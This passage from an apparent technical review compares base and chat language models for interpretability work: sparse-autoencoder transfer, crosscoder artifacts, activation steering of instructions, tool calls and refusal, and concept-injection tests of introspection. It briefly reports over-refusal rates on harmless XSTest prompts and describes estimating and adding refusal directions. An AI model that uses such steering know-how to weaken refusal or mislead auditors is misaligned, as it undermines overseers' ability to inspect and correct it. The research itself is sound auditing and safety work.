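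This evidence comes from one model of an unusual type, but Laubrock's transferred probes also did worst in the upper third of the network, at the token where the answer forms. An auditor can probably reuse a base dictionary more safely in the early and middle layers.

### Old features in new contexts

Post-training barely changes the activations at most tokens, which may help explain why transfer succeeds. Galichin and colleagues ran the same pretraining text through both models and found that the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 at 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the depth.

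The explained ratio compares the SAE's error with the distance between the two models' activations:

‖h_chat − SAE(h_chat)‖² / ‖h_chat − h_base‖²

A value below 1 means the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the base dictionary captured part of the change.

The intersection ratio measures how far the same features fire in both models:

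(features active in both models) / (features active in either model)

Each SAE allowed 100 active features per token. If 50 of the 100 are the same in both models, 150 different features are active in total, and the ratio of shared features to the total is 50/150, or 0.33. The measured ratios ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, which means 18 to 67 of the 100 features were shared.

Galichin and colleagues call this change feature drift. In their view, post-training mostly changes when existing features fire and adds few new ones. The ratios are weaker evidence for this than they appear. They chose the tokens whose activations had changed most, so typical tokens would show less turnover. A slight change in an activation can also switch features near the cut-off on or off. The researchers would have needed to compare equally distant pairs of activations within a single model to separate that instability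 from an effect of post-training.

In their case study on refusal in Gemma-2-2B, they ranked the features of the base dictionary by how much more strongly each fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once for the base model and once for the chat model. Only 5 features were in the top 64 for both models. This suggests that the chat model uses features that were already in the dictionary but did not stand out on harmful requests before post-training.

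Some of the difference may come from prompt format. The chat activations came from the last token of the chat template, and the base activations came from a line break after the request. Nakamura found that such mismatches can greatly exaggerate the effect of tuning. The 64 features also explain only part of refusal, since their best weighted sum had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the chat model's refusal direction and so accounted for about a quarter of that direction's squared length. The rest could lie in features further down the ranking or in something the base dictionary lacks. The case study therefore shows that features from the base model take part in refusal, but it can't rule out new ones.

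### How crosscoders find features specific to one model

A dictionary trained only on the base model is poorly suited to finding features that the base model never had. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024 to address this, and *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on Gemma 2 2B.

A crosscoder takes the base and chat models' activations for the same token and computes a single list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on. Each feature j has two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activation:

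ĥ_base = Σ fⱼ · dⱼ,base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ fⱼ · dⱼ,chat + b_chat

If the base model doesn't use a feature, a base direction for it does nothing to improve the reconstruction, so training should shrink that direction to zero. Lindsey and colleagues therefore compared the lengths of the two directions. Their score can be written as

Δⱼ = ½ · [ 1 + (‖dⱼ,chat‖ − ‖dⱼ,base‖) / max(‖dⱼ,chat‖, ‖dⱼ,base‖) ]

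The score is 0 for a feature that only the base model uses, 0.5 for a feature whose two directions have the same length, and 1 for a feature that only the chat model uses. Minder and colleagues called a feature chat-only if it scored at least 0.9.

The trouble is that a direction can also shrink to zero for another reason. The original crosscoder keeps few features active by adding an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error:

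λ · Σ fⱼ · (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖)

Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 2 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.8 to the base model's, and the penalty weight λ is 2. For each model, the crosscoder learns the length m that minimises (true length − m)² + 2m. The best m is 1 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, because any positive length for the base model would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the squared error. The crosscoder then labels the concept chat-only, although the base model represents it at 40% of the chat model's strength. Minder and colleagues call this error complete shrinkage.

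Minder and colleagues call a second error latent decoupling. The crosscoder may split a concept that both models have into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. The L1 penalty is the same for this pair as for one shared feature, so training doesn't favor the shared one. They found such pairs in their crosscoder, with directions that matched exactly.

To detect both errors, they developed latent scaling, which measures how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in each model. For each model, it finds the multiple β of the feature's chat contribution that best fits a target y over many texts:

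minimise Σ ‖ β · fⱼ · dⱼ,chat − y ‖²

To look for shrinkage, they set y to the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. In the example, this leftover part has length 0.8 in the base model, and the feature's chat contribution has length 1, so β is 0.8. For the chat model, they add the feature's contribution back to the leftover part, which gives a length of 2 and a β of 2. The ratio of the base β to the chat β is therefore 0.4. A feature absent from the base model would have a ratio near 0.

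To test for decoupling, they set y to the reconstructed activation instead, because another feature may already supply the concept in that reconstruction. They accepted a feature as truly chat-specific if its ratio was below 0.2 in the first test and below 0.5 in the second.

Most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder labelled as chat-only failed these tests. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length. It keeps only the strongest features across a batch of tokens, an average of 100 per token in this experiment, and sets the others to zero. Splitting a shared concept into two features now uses up more of this limited number, so training discourages the split.

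The new crosscoder labelled fewer features as chat-only, but most of them qualified as chat-specific. When the researchers compared its 3,176 highest-scoring features with the original crosscoder's 3,176, more of the new crosscoder's features qualified at every threshold. They saw similar effects in the Llama 3 family.

This correction affects how interpretable the chat-only features appear, as well as their count. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), Dumas, Minder and Nanda recall that most of the original chat-only features looked like noise. Much of this apparent illegibility came from the crosscoder itself. The features most affected by its two errors also had the lowest interpretability scores, while the BatchTopK features scored about equally well across the range. Someone who trusted the original crosscoder could have wrongly concluded that post-training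 fills a model with new, unreadable features.

### What the chat-specific features respond to

Many of the surviving features have recognisable meanings. One responds to false statements by the user, and it fired strongly on a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas but not at all on the claim that it is in Paris. Another responds to personal questions. Its strength was 57 when the user asked about times the model was scared and 16 when the question was about people in general. Separate features respond to requests for dangerous instructions and to offensive stereotypes, so refusal has several distinguishable triggers inside the model.

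Many chat-specific features fire on the chat template rather than the user's words. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on template tokens, and that 67% had at least a third of their activity there. They also fed the later layers of the chat model its own activations at template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. This brought the output at least as close to the chat model's normal output as adding the more chat-specific half of the crosscoder's features to the base activations did.

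Template tokens therefore carry much of what distinguishes a chat model. Reusing a base model's dictionary is awkward because ordinary pretraining text rarely contains these tokens in their chat role. Training a dictionary on such text provides few examples for learning or naming the features that activate on them.

Even a good crosscoder misses much of the difference between a base model and its chat version. Minder and colleagues added the chat-minus-base difference for every crosscoder feature to the base activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. This closed 59% of the gap in output between base and chat activations, measured by KL divergence, and 78% over the first nine tokens they measured. The two models also differ most on these early tokens, as Lin and colleagues had found from the outputs alone. Over full responses, the part of the chat activation that the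 crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it did reconstruct.

Dumas and colleagues did better by training an SAE directly on the difference between the two activations, h_chat − h_base. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, and its chat-specific features were also highly interpretable. An SAE trained only on the chat model also produced interpretable chat-specific features, which were identified with latent scaling. Crosscoders tend to learn shared features because one shared feature can help reconstruct both activations, so they tend to include a chat-specific feature only if it is especially important.

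These findings are compatible with feature drift, the view that post-training mostly reuses old features, because a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that fires in new contexts. It computes one activation strength per feature for both models, so a concept that is active on harmful requests in the chat model but only on fiction in the base model can end up as a separate chat-only feature. The number of chat-only features therefore doesn't measure how many new concepts the chat model has learned.

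### Do the old descriptions stay true?

If researchers named a feature from the texts that activate it in the base model, and it activates on other texts in the chat model, its description may be incomplete or misleading even though its direction has not changed. Reconstruction scores cannot detect this problem, which is caused by drift in what activates the feature.

Suppose a feature described as "weapons" fires on 100 passages in the base model, and 90 of them mention weapons. In the chat model, it fires on the same 100 passages and on 50 requests for other kinds of dangerous help. The description now fits 90 of 150 texts, or 60%. The SAE could still reconstruct the activations as well as before, but an auditor who trusted the old description would misread the 50 requests, which are a third of the texts the feature fires on.

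Some researchers assume that a feature's description still applies after fine-tuning. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) bases this assumption on earlier work suggesting that features usually keep representing similar concepts. It reports that training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems mainly changed a small subset of features. Removing these features quickly lowered the model's mathematics score, while removing random ones did little harm. If changes are usually this concentrated, an auditor could recheck the few features that changed and keep the other descriptions. But the starting model was already a chat model and the training was narrow, so turning a base model into a chat model might change many more features.

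Evidence on features whose activity changes is mixed. When Dumas and colleagues applied latent scaling to a base SAE running on the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, the features it flagged as chat-specific were not interpretable. They suggest possible causes, including interference from template tokens, too small a dictionary and too large a difference between the models. However, Galichin and colleagues recount that OpenAI researchers found interpretable "misaligned persona" features in base models, and that these features became stronger after fine-tuning on harmful material.

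None of these studies reports the direct test, which would be to check how well descriptions written from base-model activations predict when the same features fire in the chat model. Until someone runs it, an auditor should treat a base-model description as a hypothesis and check it against conversations in the chat model's own template.

### The missing comparison of interpretability scores

Researchers often have a language model read texts that activate a feature and write a description of the feature. A second model, or the same one in a separate run, then uses only the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature. The accuracy of these predictions is the automated interpretability score, and 50% is no better than guessing when half of the texts activate the feature.

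This method could settle the main question fairly easily, but no one seems to have published such scores for matched dictionaries from a base model and its chat version. The closest studies each cover only part of the comparison. Minder and colleagues used interpretability scores to compare two kinds of crosscoder. *Llama Scope* (2024) used GPT-4o to rate features from Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, and in a manual check of some of those features, about 10% were uninterpretable. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained dictionaries on chat versions of Qwen3, but evaluated them by reconstruction and by their effect on the model's predictions.

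Scores from separate projects, even if both existed, wouldn't show whether a chat model's features are as interpretable as a base model's, because the projects would also use different dictionaries, texts and judges. Technical choices can also shift the scores in either direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that removing the influence of a few extremely large activations from SAE training raised interpretability scores for the most important features in GPT-2, three Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, but lowered them in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

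Post-training can change where such activations occur. Kissane and colleagues found that all the exceptionally large activations in the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B were at the start-of-text token, while in the chat version 71% were at other positions among the first ten tokens. A difference in interpretability scores between a base model and its chat version could therefore come from these few activations rather than from a difference in the concepts the models represent.

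A fair comparison would require training the same kind of SAE on both models, with the same mixture of pretraining text and chats, and using the same judge for all the features. It would also need to report results for template tokens separately, since including or excluding them could change the overall result.

### Can random features pass the tests?

A deeper problem with all these scores is that an SAE may do well on them without learning anything meaningful. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so that they could check which ones an SAE recovered. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common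 ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

They then trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but fixed parts of the dictionaries at random values or kept them close to a random start. The partly random dictionaries came close to fully trained ones on the standard measures:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
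| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The strongest variant fixed the features' directions only partly. Each direction could move until its cosine similarity with its random start fell to 0.8. That allows a sideways component of 0.6 for a direction of length 1, which is a lot of freedom in a space with 2,304 dimensions. With the directions completely fixed, variance explained fell to 0.58. Learning improves a dictionary, but the usual scores capture too little of the improvement.

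These results weaken the evidence on both sides of the comparison. A base dictionary could reconstruct a chat model's activations well even if many of its features did not correspond to concepts the model uses. Similar interpretability scores for a base and a chat dictionary also would not prove that the two models are equally easy to interpret. The minimum check is to train a partly random dictionary on each model and measure how much better the fully trained one scores. Korznikov and colleagues did not test crosscoders, so how much this problem affects them is unknown.

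### Looking at neurons instead

If trained dictionaries are this hard to judge, researchers could examine a model's own neurons instead. The usual objection is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The standard explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron has to help represent several.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata now thinks that a famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1, which seemed to respond to both cats and cars, detects a V shape they share. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function if you count positive and negative activations separately.

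The essay is framed as a working hypothesis, and reactions to it were divided. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks the field understands under 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models.

More systematic work supports part of the argument. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly.

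The companion's sparsity results come from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many blocks of neurons. Keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks raised the prediction loss by 2.9%. The model appears to be the post-trained version, since its name lacks the "Base" that Qwen's developers normally add for base models. If so, this is direct evidence that a chat model's neurons can be fairly legible, but it doesn't show whether post-training made them more or less legible.

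The result also looks less favourable in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, an auditor would have far more of them to read.

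Because post-training normally keeps every neuron in the same place, researchers can compare a neuron in a base model with the same neuron in its chat version without training a dictionary or matching features. They would still need to check whether it fires on the same text. Lee and colleagues studied toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium. After DPO, a description of what each neuron adds to the residual stream would still have been accurate, but a description of when it fires would have needed revision.

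## Are chat models easier or harder to steer?

Chat models are often easier to steer than their base models, at least towards following an instruction or calling a particular tool, but the advantage varies with model size and disappears on some tests. Part of the advantage seems to come from a tighter link between activations and output, which would not make a chat model's representations easier to read. The pattern is less consistent for refusal. Base models already refuse many harmful requests, and different post-training methods give refusal different directions, so a vector found in one version of a model may have little effect in another.

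### What a steering test measures

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Suppose the activations on polite and rude requests differ because of the word "please". A probe can separate the two groups even if no later layer responds to the difference. Steering tests whether later layers respond by shifting the activations along the direction that separates the groups, while keeping the prompt the same. If the answer changes, and a random vector of the same length has no such effect, the direction influences the output.

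Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measure the size of this influence on questions with two possible answers. At each steering strength λ, they subtract the model's raw score (logit) for the unwanted answer from its score for the wanted one:

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

They then fit a straight line to the average m at several strengths and call its slope the steerability. If the average is −1 without steering, 0 at λ = 1 and 1 at λ = 2, the slope is 1. A model that is already very likely to give the wanted answer without steering can still have a slope near zero, because the slope measures only how much steering changes m.

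Even if steering along a direction works, the model may not move along it in ordinary use. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, checked this on five chat models. They took two requests that needed different tools and added the difference between the two requests' activations while the model processed the first. At the layers where this clearly shifted the model's preference, adding only the part of the difference along their steering direction had 30% to 84% as much effect. The models' own choice of tool therefore depended partly on that direction.

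### Instructions turned into vectors

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of base and chat models, using formatting instructions. They wrote each request twice, once plain and once with an added instruction, such as to answer only in lowercase. The average difference in activations between the two versions gave a vector for that instruction. In four chat models, adding the vectors while the models processed plain requests raised the share of answers that followed the corresponding instruction from about 10% to about 30%.

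Stolfo and colleagues then used the chat models' vectors on the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and both followed the formats more often. For the 2B model, but not the 9B, they report that the chat vectors worked better than the base model's own, whether or not the prompt also spelled out the instruction. Increasing the strength of a brevity vector from the 9B chat model also made the 9B base model's answers shorter.

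Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, followed the effect through post-training. For each of 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving a word's opposite, they built a function vector from the outputs of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They first averaged each head's output at the last token over prompts that state the task. They then inserted these averages, one head at a time, into prompts with irrelevant text in place of the instruction, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. A task's function vector is the sum of its averages for the 20 heads that raised this probability most across tasks.

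The researchers tested the vector by adding it about a third of the way through the network while the model read a bare prompt such as "Egypt", with no hint that it should name the capital. In the best models, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50%. The vectors were much more effective in post-trained models than in base models. In OLMo 2 7B, they became more effective after SFT and again after DPO, but the final stage, reinforcement learning, changed little.

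Without steering, the same four checkpoints performed almost equally well:

| OLMo 2 7B, no steering | Bare question | Written instruction | Ten worked examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 16.9% | 82.4% | 72.9% |
| After SFT | 14.8% | 83.9% | 77.4% |
| After DPO | 14.0% | 83.2% | 76.9% |
| Final | 14.7% | 83.6% | 77.4% |

The base model could already do these tasks when the prompt contained a suitable instruction. Its weaker response to the vectors is therefore probably not caused by an inability to do the tasks, which is a common problem in comparisons of base and chat models.

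The improvement was also specific to instructions. Vectors built from worked examples were effective at every OLMo 2 checkpoint, including the base model. In the base versions of Llama, the heads that responded only to instructions were several layers deeper, on average, than those that responded only to examples. In the chat versions, the two groups were at almost the same depth. Davidson and colleagues suggest that post-training adds a separate mechanism for working out a task from an instruction and leaves the older mechanism for learning from examples mostly unchanged.

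Vectors from the chat models also steered three of the five base models tested, with accuracy close to that of the steered chat models. In the two Llama 3.2 base models, the chat vectors had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. Results also depended on the layer where the researchers added the vector. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B responded best to instruction vectors added almost halfway through the model, and a third of the way through was a poor choice. Choosing the best layer for each model raised the scores but did not change the overall pattern.

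### Steering the choice of a tool

Many chat models can call tools by writing commands for other software to carry out. Wu and colleagues gave models a list of 15 tools, such as a calculator and a translator, and a request that needed one of them. For each tool, they averaged the last-layer activation over two example requests. To steer from tool a to tool b, they added 0.7 times the difference between the two tools' averages at the last token of the prompt. A trial succeeded only if the model wrote b's full name.

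They tried all 210 ordered pairs of tools on requests that they had not used to build the vectors:

| Calls switched to the target tool | Base | Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 270M | 7% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 60% |

The chat model was easier to steer in every pair except the smallest. The practical ceiling for the larger chat models was about 79%, because four tool names began with "get" and last-layer steering directly changes only the first token the model writes. This ceiling probably narrowed the measured gap at 27B.

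Some base models often chose the wrong tool before any steering, which might have made them look less steerable. Counting only the pairs in which the unsteered model chose correctly barely changes the comparison. For Gemma 3 4B, the rates become 26% for the base model and 58% for the chat model, and for Llama they become 46% and 60%. Prompt format is a more serious concern, because the chat models received their templates while the base models received plain text. These figures therefore combine the effects of training and format.

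Stronger steering narrowed the gap between the base and chat versions. With only five tools and the full difference between the averages, the base version of Gemma 3 27B switched in 58 of 60 trials and the chat version in all 60. For Gemma 3 4B, the base version switched in 46 trials and the chat version in all 60.

The results on more realistic tools were mixed. ToolBench contains real programming interfaces grouped by domain, and Wu and colleagues tested three from each of five domains. Steering moved the chat version of Gemma 3 4B to the right domain in all 30 trials, but the base version in only 27%. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, some base models did as well as their chat versions or better. Llama's base and chat versions tied on both parts. On the airline tasks, the base version of Gemma 3 27B switched in 97% of trials and its chat version in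 77%. Each of these figures comes from about 30 trials. The scoring rule accepted a tool name if its beginning matched, and the test requests were also used to build the vectors. These results are weaker evidence than the 15-tool results, but they count against a general rule that tuning makes models easier to steer. The larger Olmo 3 model that Heidari and colleagues tested also counts against it, because that model responded most strongly to steering before any post-training.

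Wu and colleagues also counted SAE features that responded to just one tool. The 270-million-parameter base model had 77 of these in its deepest tested layer, compared with 16 in the chat version. Steering had no measurable effect on either model, so tool-specific features alone were not enough to make a model steerable. But both models named the requested tool only at chance level, which makes them a poor test of whether these features control tool choice.

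Feature counts were also a poor guide to steerability in models that could do the task. Halfway through the layers of Gemma 3 4B, the base version had 49 tool-specific features and the chat version had 50, but the chat version was about twice as steerable. The two counts come from separate dictionaries, which limits how well they can be compared.

### Refusal before and after tuning

Base models refuse harmful requests too, though less often than chat models. The base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. These figures count answers that begin with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", so they probably miss some refusals.

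Newer base models might have learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts in their pretraining data. That explanation fits LLaMA 1 less well, because it refused about half of the requests even though its training data predate ChatGPT. Its refusals were short, and the reason given was sometimes that it did not understand the request or could not do it, whereas its chat version gave long moral explanations. The prompt also mattered a great deal, because a base model's refusal rate partly reflects its prediction of how the character in the prompt would respond. Pythia 12B, another base model, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain dialogue layout and 100% when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant.

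Adding a refusal direction made the three base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests, whether the direction came from the base model or the chat model. For Gemma 2 9B, the base model responds to the chat model's direction, but Du and colleagues found that the chat model hardly responds to the base model's.

The instruction vectors that transferred successfully also went from chat models to base models. An auditor would usually want to go the other way, studying a base model once and reusing the results on each chat model derived from it. The truth direction is an encouraging exception, since the base model's version steered the chat model about as well as the chat model's own.

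Different post-training methods can also change refusal in different ways, even when they start from the same base model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests. The methods were ordinary SFT, SFT on examples that reason about whether a request is safe before responding, and ORPO, a preference method that trains on a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt. The researchers then computed a refusal direction for each trained version.

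All the resulting refusal directions moved away from the base model's and from one another. The SFT and ORPO directions stayed closer to each other than to the direction from training on reasoning, and in Gemma their cosine similarity was still 0.72 late in the network. In Llama and Qwen models trained with SFT or ORPO, the refusal signal, measured as the distance between harmful and harmless prompts relative to the size of the activations, peaked in the later part of the network and then fell. In those trained on reasoning, it rose gradually through the layers.

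The comparison does not fully isolate the training method. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so the ORPO version used a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the two SFT versions shared 20,000. The models also differed in how often they refused harmless XSTest prompts that sound dangerous. Gemma refused 36.0% of them after ordinary SFT, 31.6% after ORPO and 0.8% after training on reasoning. Some of the difference between the directions may reflect what each model learned to refuse, rather than a different way of computing the same decision.

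Two chat models with the same base model can have different refusal directions, as might be expected if post-training changes when existing refusal features activate. Whatever the cause, an auditor needs to estimate the direction separately for each model, which took Nguyen and colleagues 256 pairs of prompts.

### Why steering sometimes fails

Steering is less reliable than its best-known successes suggest. According to Bhattarai and Alhanai, Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that the effect of steering varied widely between concepts and often depended more on the dataset used to build the vector than on the model. In 2025, Braun and colleagues found that steering Llama models worked better when individual activations lined up with the steering direction.

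Bhattarai and Alhanai extended this work to six chat models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio:

‖μ‖² / (total variance of the positive examples + total variance of the negative examples)

Here μ is the steering vector, the difference between the two class means. If μ has length 2 and each class has a total variance of 2, the ratio is 4/4, or 1. If the variance of each class is four times as large, the ratio falls to 0.25. Across models, datasets and layers, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that classes are easier to steer when they separate well along the line between their means.

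In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio mainly tracked how closely μ matched that direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Weak steering may therefore mean that the examples produced a poor vector, even if the model represents the concept well. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested only chat models, so their results cannot show whether post-training improves the ratio. They show why a comparison of base and chat models needs to use the same examples for both, since a dataset that suits one model could by itself produce a difference in steerability.

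Poor examples can harm steering far more than reading. Wu and colleagues rebuilt their tool vectors from ambiguous requests, such as whether to bring a jacket to Oslo, and tested them on the chat version of Gemma 3 4B. The vectors identified the right tool in 26 of 30 trials, compared with all 30 before, while successful steering fell from 28 trials to 12. Steering between near-synonyms, such as sending an email and sending a message, also failed every time because their vectors were almost parallel.

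A vector's name can also misdescribe its effect. Stolfo and colleagues built vectors from instructions not to use a given word, but adding them made the word more likely, so they had to subtract a vector for including the word instead. Other vectors may have side effects that measuring only the intended behaviour would miss. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) gives the example of an "evil" direction that might make a model add false details to a summary.

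### A clearer representation or a tighter link to the output?

A chat model could be easier to steer because it represents the relevant concept more clearly, or because the same representation has more influence on its output. Only a clearer representation would make the model easier to inspect with a probe.

The tool-calling results mostly support a tighter link. Wu and colleagues found that, at the last layer, the chat models' steering directions aligned with the target token's output vector 1.5 to 1.9 times as strongly as the base models' did.

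Suppose that in two models, a steering direction has length 50 and the target tool's output vector has length 1, but the cosine similarity between them is 0.10 in the first model and 0.17 in the second. Ignoring each model's final rescaling, adding 0.7 times the direction raises the target tool's score by 3.5 in the first model and about 6 in the second. If the original tool leads by 5 points, steering changes the tool call only in the second model, even if a probe could read the requested tool equally well in both.

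Reading accuracy was about equal where steering differed most. With the same plain prompt, tool vectors identified the right tool from last-layer activations 57% of the time in the base version of Gemma 3 4B and 55% of the time in the chat version. In two middle layers, accuracy was higher in the chat model (68% vs. 60% and 62% vs. 55%). These tests used a different set of tools from the main steering experiment. Reading accuracy may also reflect the topic of the request more than the model's choice of tool, because in a related test a small text encoder that saw only the request did about as well as the activations.

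Function vectors provide some evidence that post-training makes a model's representation of the task clearer, rather than only strengthening its link to the output. Davidson and colleagues found that vectors from chat models steered three base models well, even though base models lack the strengthened link. The base models' later layers could already act on a good task vector, so post-training probably improved how the earlier layers derive one from an instruction.

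The chat vectors might instead have worked better because they were longer. A function vector is a sum of head outputs, and those outputs could be larger in chat models. Adding the same vector twice sometimes helped about as much as adding a second, different vector, so length does matter. Repeating the transfer with vectors of equal length would show how much of the advantage comes from their direction.

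Comparing base and chat models in the middle layers could help settle the question for tool choice. In three chat models, Wu and colleagues removed the part of the steering direction that directly raises the scores of tool names and restored the remainder to the original length. In a middle layer, the remainder switched 92% to 100% as many calls as the full direction, but at the last layer it switched at most 2 of 210. These chat models therefore have a steerable representation of the choice before the output stage. Wu and colleagues compared base and chat steering only at the last layer, where the direct effect on tool-name scores matters most. If base models proved equally steerable in the middle layers, the extra steerability of chat models would come mainly from that direct effect.

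## Can chat models report their own internal states better than base models?

Chat models can sometimes report changes to their internal states that base models don't. When researchers add a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it detects anything, some chat models answer yes in a fair share of cases, and almost never when the activations are unchanged. The base models answer yes about as often whether or not a concept was added. In one model family, this ability appeared during preference training, not supervised fine-tuning. But many chat models miss most of the added concepts, and they may be reacting to anything unusual.

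### Adding a concept and asking about it

A model can describe itself correctly without using its internal state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined a test in which chat models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did at least as well as the chat models, so success did not require access to the activations.

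Concept injection avoids this problem by changing the activations while the prompt stays the same. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2025, built a vector for each of 50 words:

v = h("Tell me about bread") − mean of h("Tell me about …") over other words

Here h is the activation just before the model's reply. The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half the trials. The researcher then adds αv to the residual stream and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

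Lindsey counted a success only if the model answered coherently, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Without the requirement on order, a steered model could start writing about bread and then infer the injection from its own words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. None of the finished Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

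Detecting an injection is stronger evidence that a model can report its internal states than naming the injected concept is. Adding a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to write "bread" anyway, but the vector has no obvious connection to answering "yes" when asked whether a concept was injected.

### Why only the difference counts

Two rates describe how well a model detects injections:

detection rate = share of injected trials in which the model claims to detect something

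false-positive rate = share of trials without an injection in which it makes the same claim

Neither the detection rate nor the false-positive rate is informative alone. A model that always outputs "yes" has a detection rate of 100%, but its answers don't indicate whether an injection occurred. Subtracting the false-positive rate from the detection rate gives 0 for that model, and 40 percentage points for a model that outputs "yes" on 40% of trials with an injection and never on trials without one.

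In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's accuracy at detecting injections was 75.2% with no extra document in the prompt, but only 37.9% with a document favourable to introspection, largely because the false-positive rate rose to 97%. If half of the trials contained an injection, the model still said yes in about 73% of the trials that had one, which would look impressive without the false-positive rate.

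Injection can also push a model towards answering "yes" to any question, a problem that *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) raises for yes-or-no tests in general. Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors while Opus 4.1 answered unrelated questions it normally answers "no" to, and found no increase in "yes" answers. But Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report that Godet found a similar push towards "yes" in Mistral-22B on control questions, such as whether 1 + 1 = 3.

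### Base and chat models on the same test

When Lindsey subtracted false positives from successes, none of the base models tested scored above zero. Macar and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3 27B. The base model claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42.3% of trials without one. At the same injection strength, the chat model claimed to detect one in 38.2% of injected trials and in none of the others, so its claims depended on whether there was an injection.

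Detection rates for individual concepts varied widely around that average. In 100 trials per concept, the chat model detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. It detected "garlic" every time. After an injection of "mirrors", it denied detecting anything and then wrote about the limits of self-perception, so the vector had probably influenced the answer even though the model didn't report it.

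The chat template does not explain the gap between the two models. The base model received the dialogue as plain text with "User:" and "Assistant:" labels. When the chat model received plain text too, it detected fewer injections but still made no false claims.

A harder problem is that a base model may treat the prompt as a story to continue. In a story about injected thoughts, a character could plausibly answer "yes" whether or not a thought was injected. The chat model also began to make false claims when Macar and colleagues presented the test as a story or a conversation between two named characters. So part of what post-training adds may be the habit of answering as the Assistant, the character a chat model plays, rather than a new kind of access to its activations.

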